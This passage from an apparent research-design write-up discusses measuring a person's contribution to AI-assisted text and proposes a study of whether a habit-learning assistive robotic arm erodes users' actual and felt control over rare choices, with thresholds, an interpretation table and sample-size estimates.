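I(y) measures, in bits, how improbable the text is under the language model without the person's input x, and I(y | x) measures the same thing with that input. If the input lowers the value from 10 bits to 2, the person's measured contribution is 80%. In a test on 1,500 pairs of texts with clearly different scores, human judges agreed with the measure about which text had more human input 96% of the time. However, an idea that someone copied from a chatbot into their prompt counts as entirely their own, so the measure cannot replace the private record.

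### What would count as erosion

The main result would be the change in influence over the rare object between the first two sessions and the last two. Overall success would be a poor substitute because it would drop by only three percentage points if the success rate for an object wanted 10% of the time fell from 70% to 40%.

The researchers should set a threshold for erosion before they start. For example, they could say actual control had eroded if influence fell by at least 0.1 more in the habit group than in the signal-only group, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A loss already present in the first session would be an effect of the assistance, but not erosion over time. A similar threshold for ratings, perhaps 10 points, would define erosion of felt control.

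| Influence over rare goals | Control ratings on successful trials | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Users lose control and feel the loss |
| Falls | Steady or rising | Users lose control without feeling it |
| Steady or rising | Fall | Only the sense of control erodes |
| Steady or rising | Steady or rising | No sign of erosion |

Authorship would need to be judged separately. It would have eroded if participants increasingly adopted the screen's suggestions over the ideas they had recorded, or felt less and less that their choices were their own. If they also claimed more of the suggestions as their own ideas, ratings alone would not show that they were setting aside their recorded ideas more often.

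If influence fell, replays could help explain why. In the two-cup example, software that starts with no knowledge of the user follows the signal, and influence is 0.4. Once it has learned that the user wants A more than 70% of the time, a single "B" signal no longer outweighs the habit, and influence drops to 0 although the user has not changed. Replaying signals from the first week through the software from the last week would reveal this effect of the software's learning, and replaying signals from the last week through the original software would show whether users had started to steer less carefully.

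If rare goals succeed about 70% of the time and the true change in influence varies between people by about 0.1, the study would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of 0.1. Few laboratories could recruit that many people who depend on a robotic arm. With fewer participants, researchers could collect many more trials from each and switch between the policies in random order, but habits formed under one policy might carry over to another.

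They should also ask participants, before and after the month, how many wrong objects they would accept in exchange for less effort. Someone who knows the arm will usually bring the common object, and prefers that to answering questions, has chosen to give up influence over single trials. But they have not knowingly made that choice if they believe the arm would still have brought the rare object when they wanted it.
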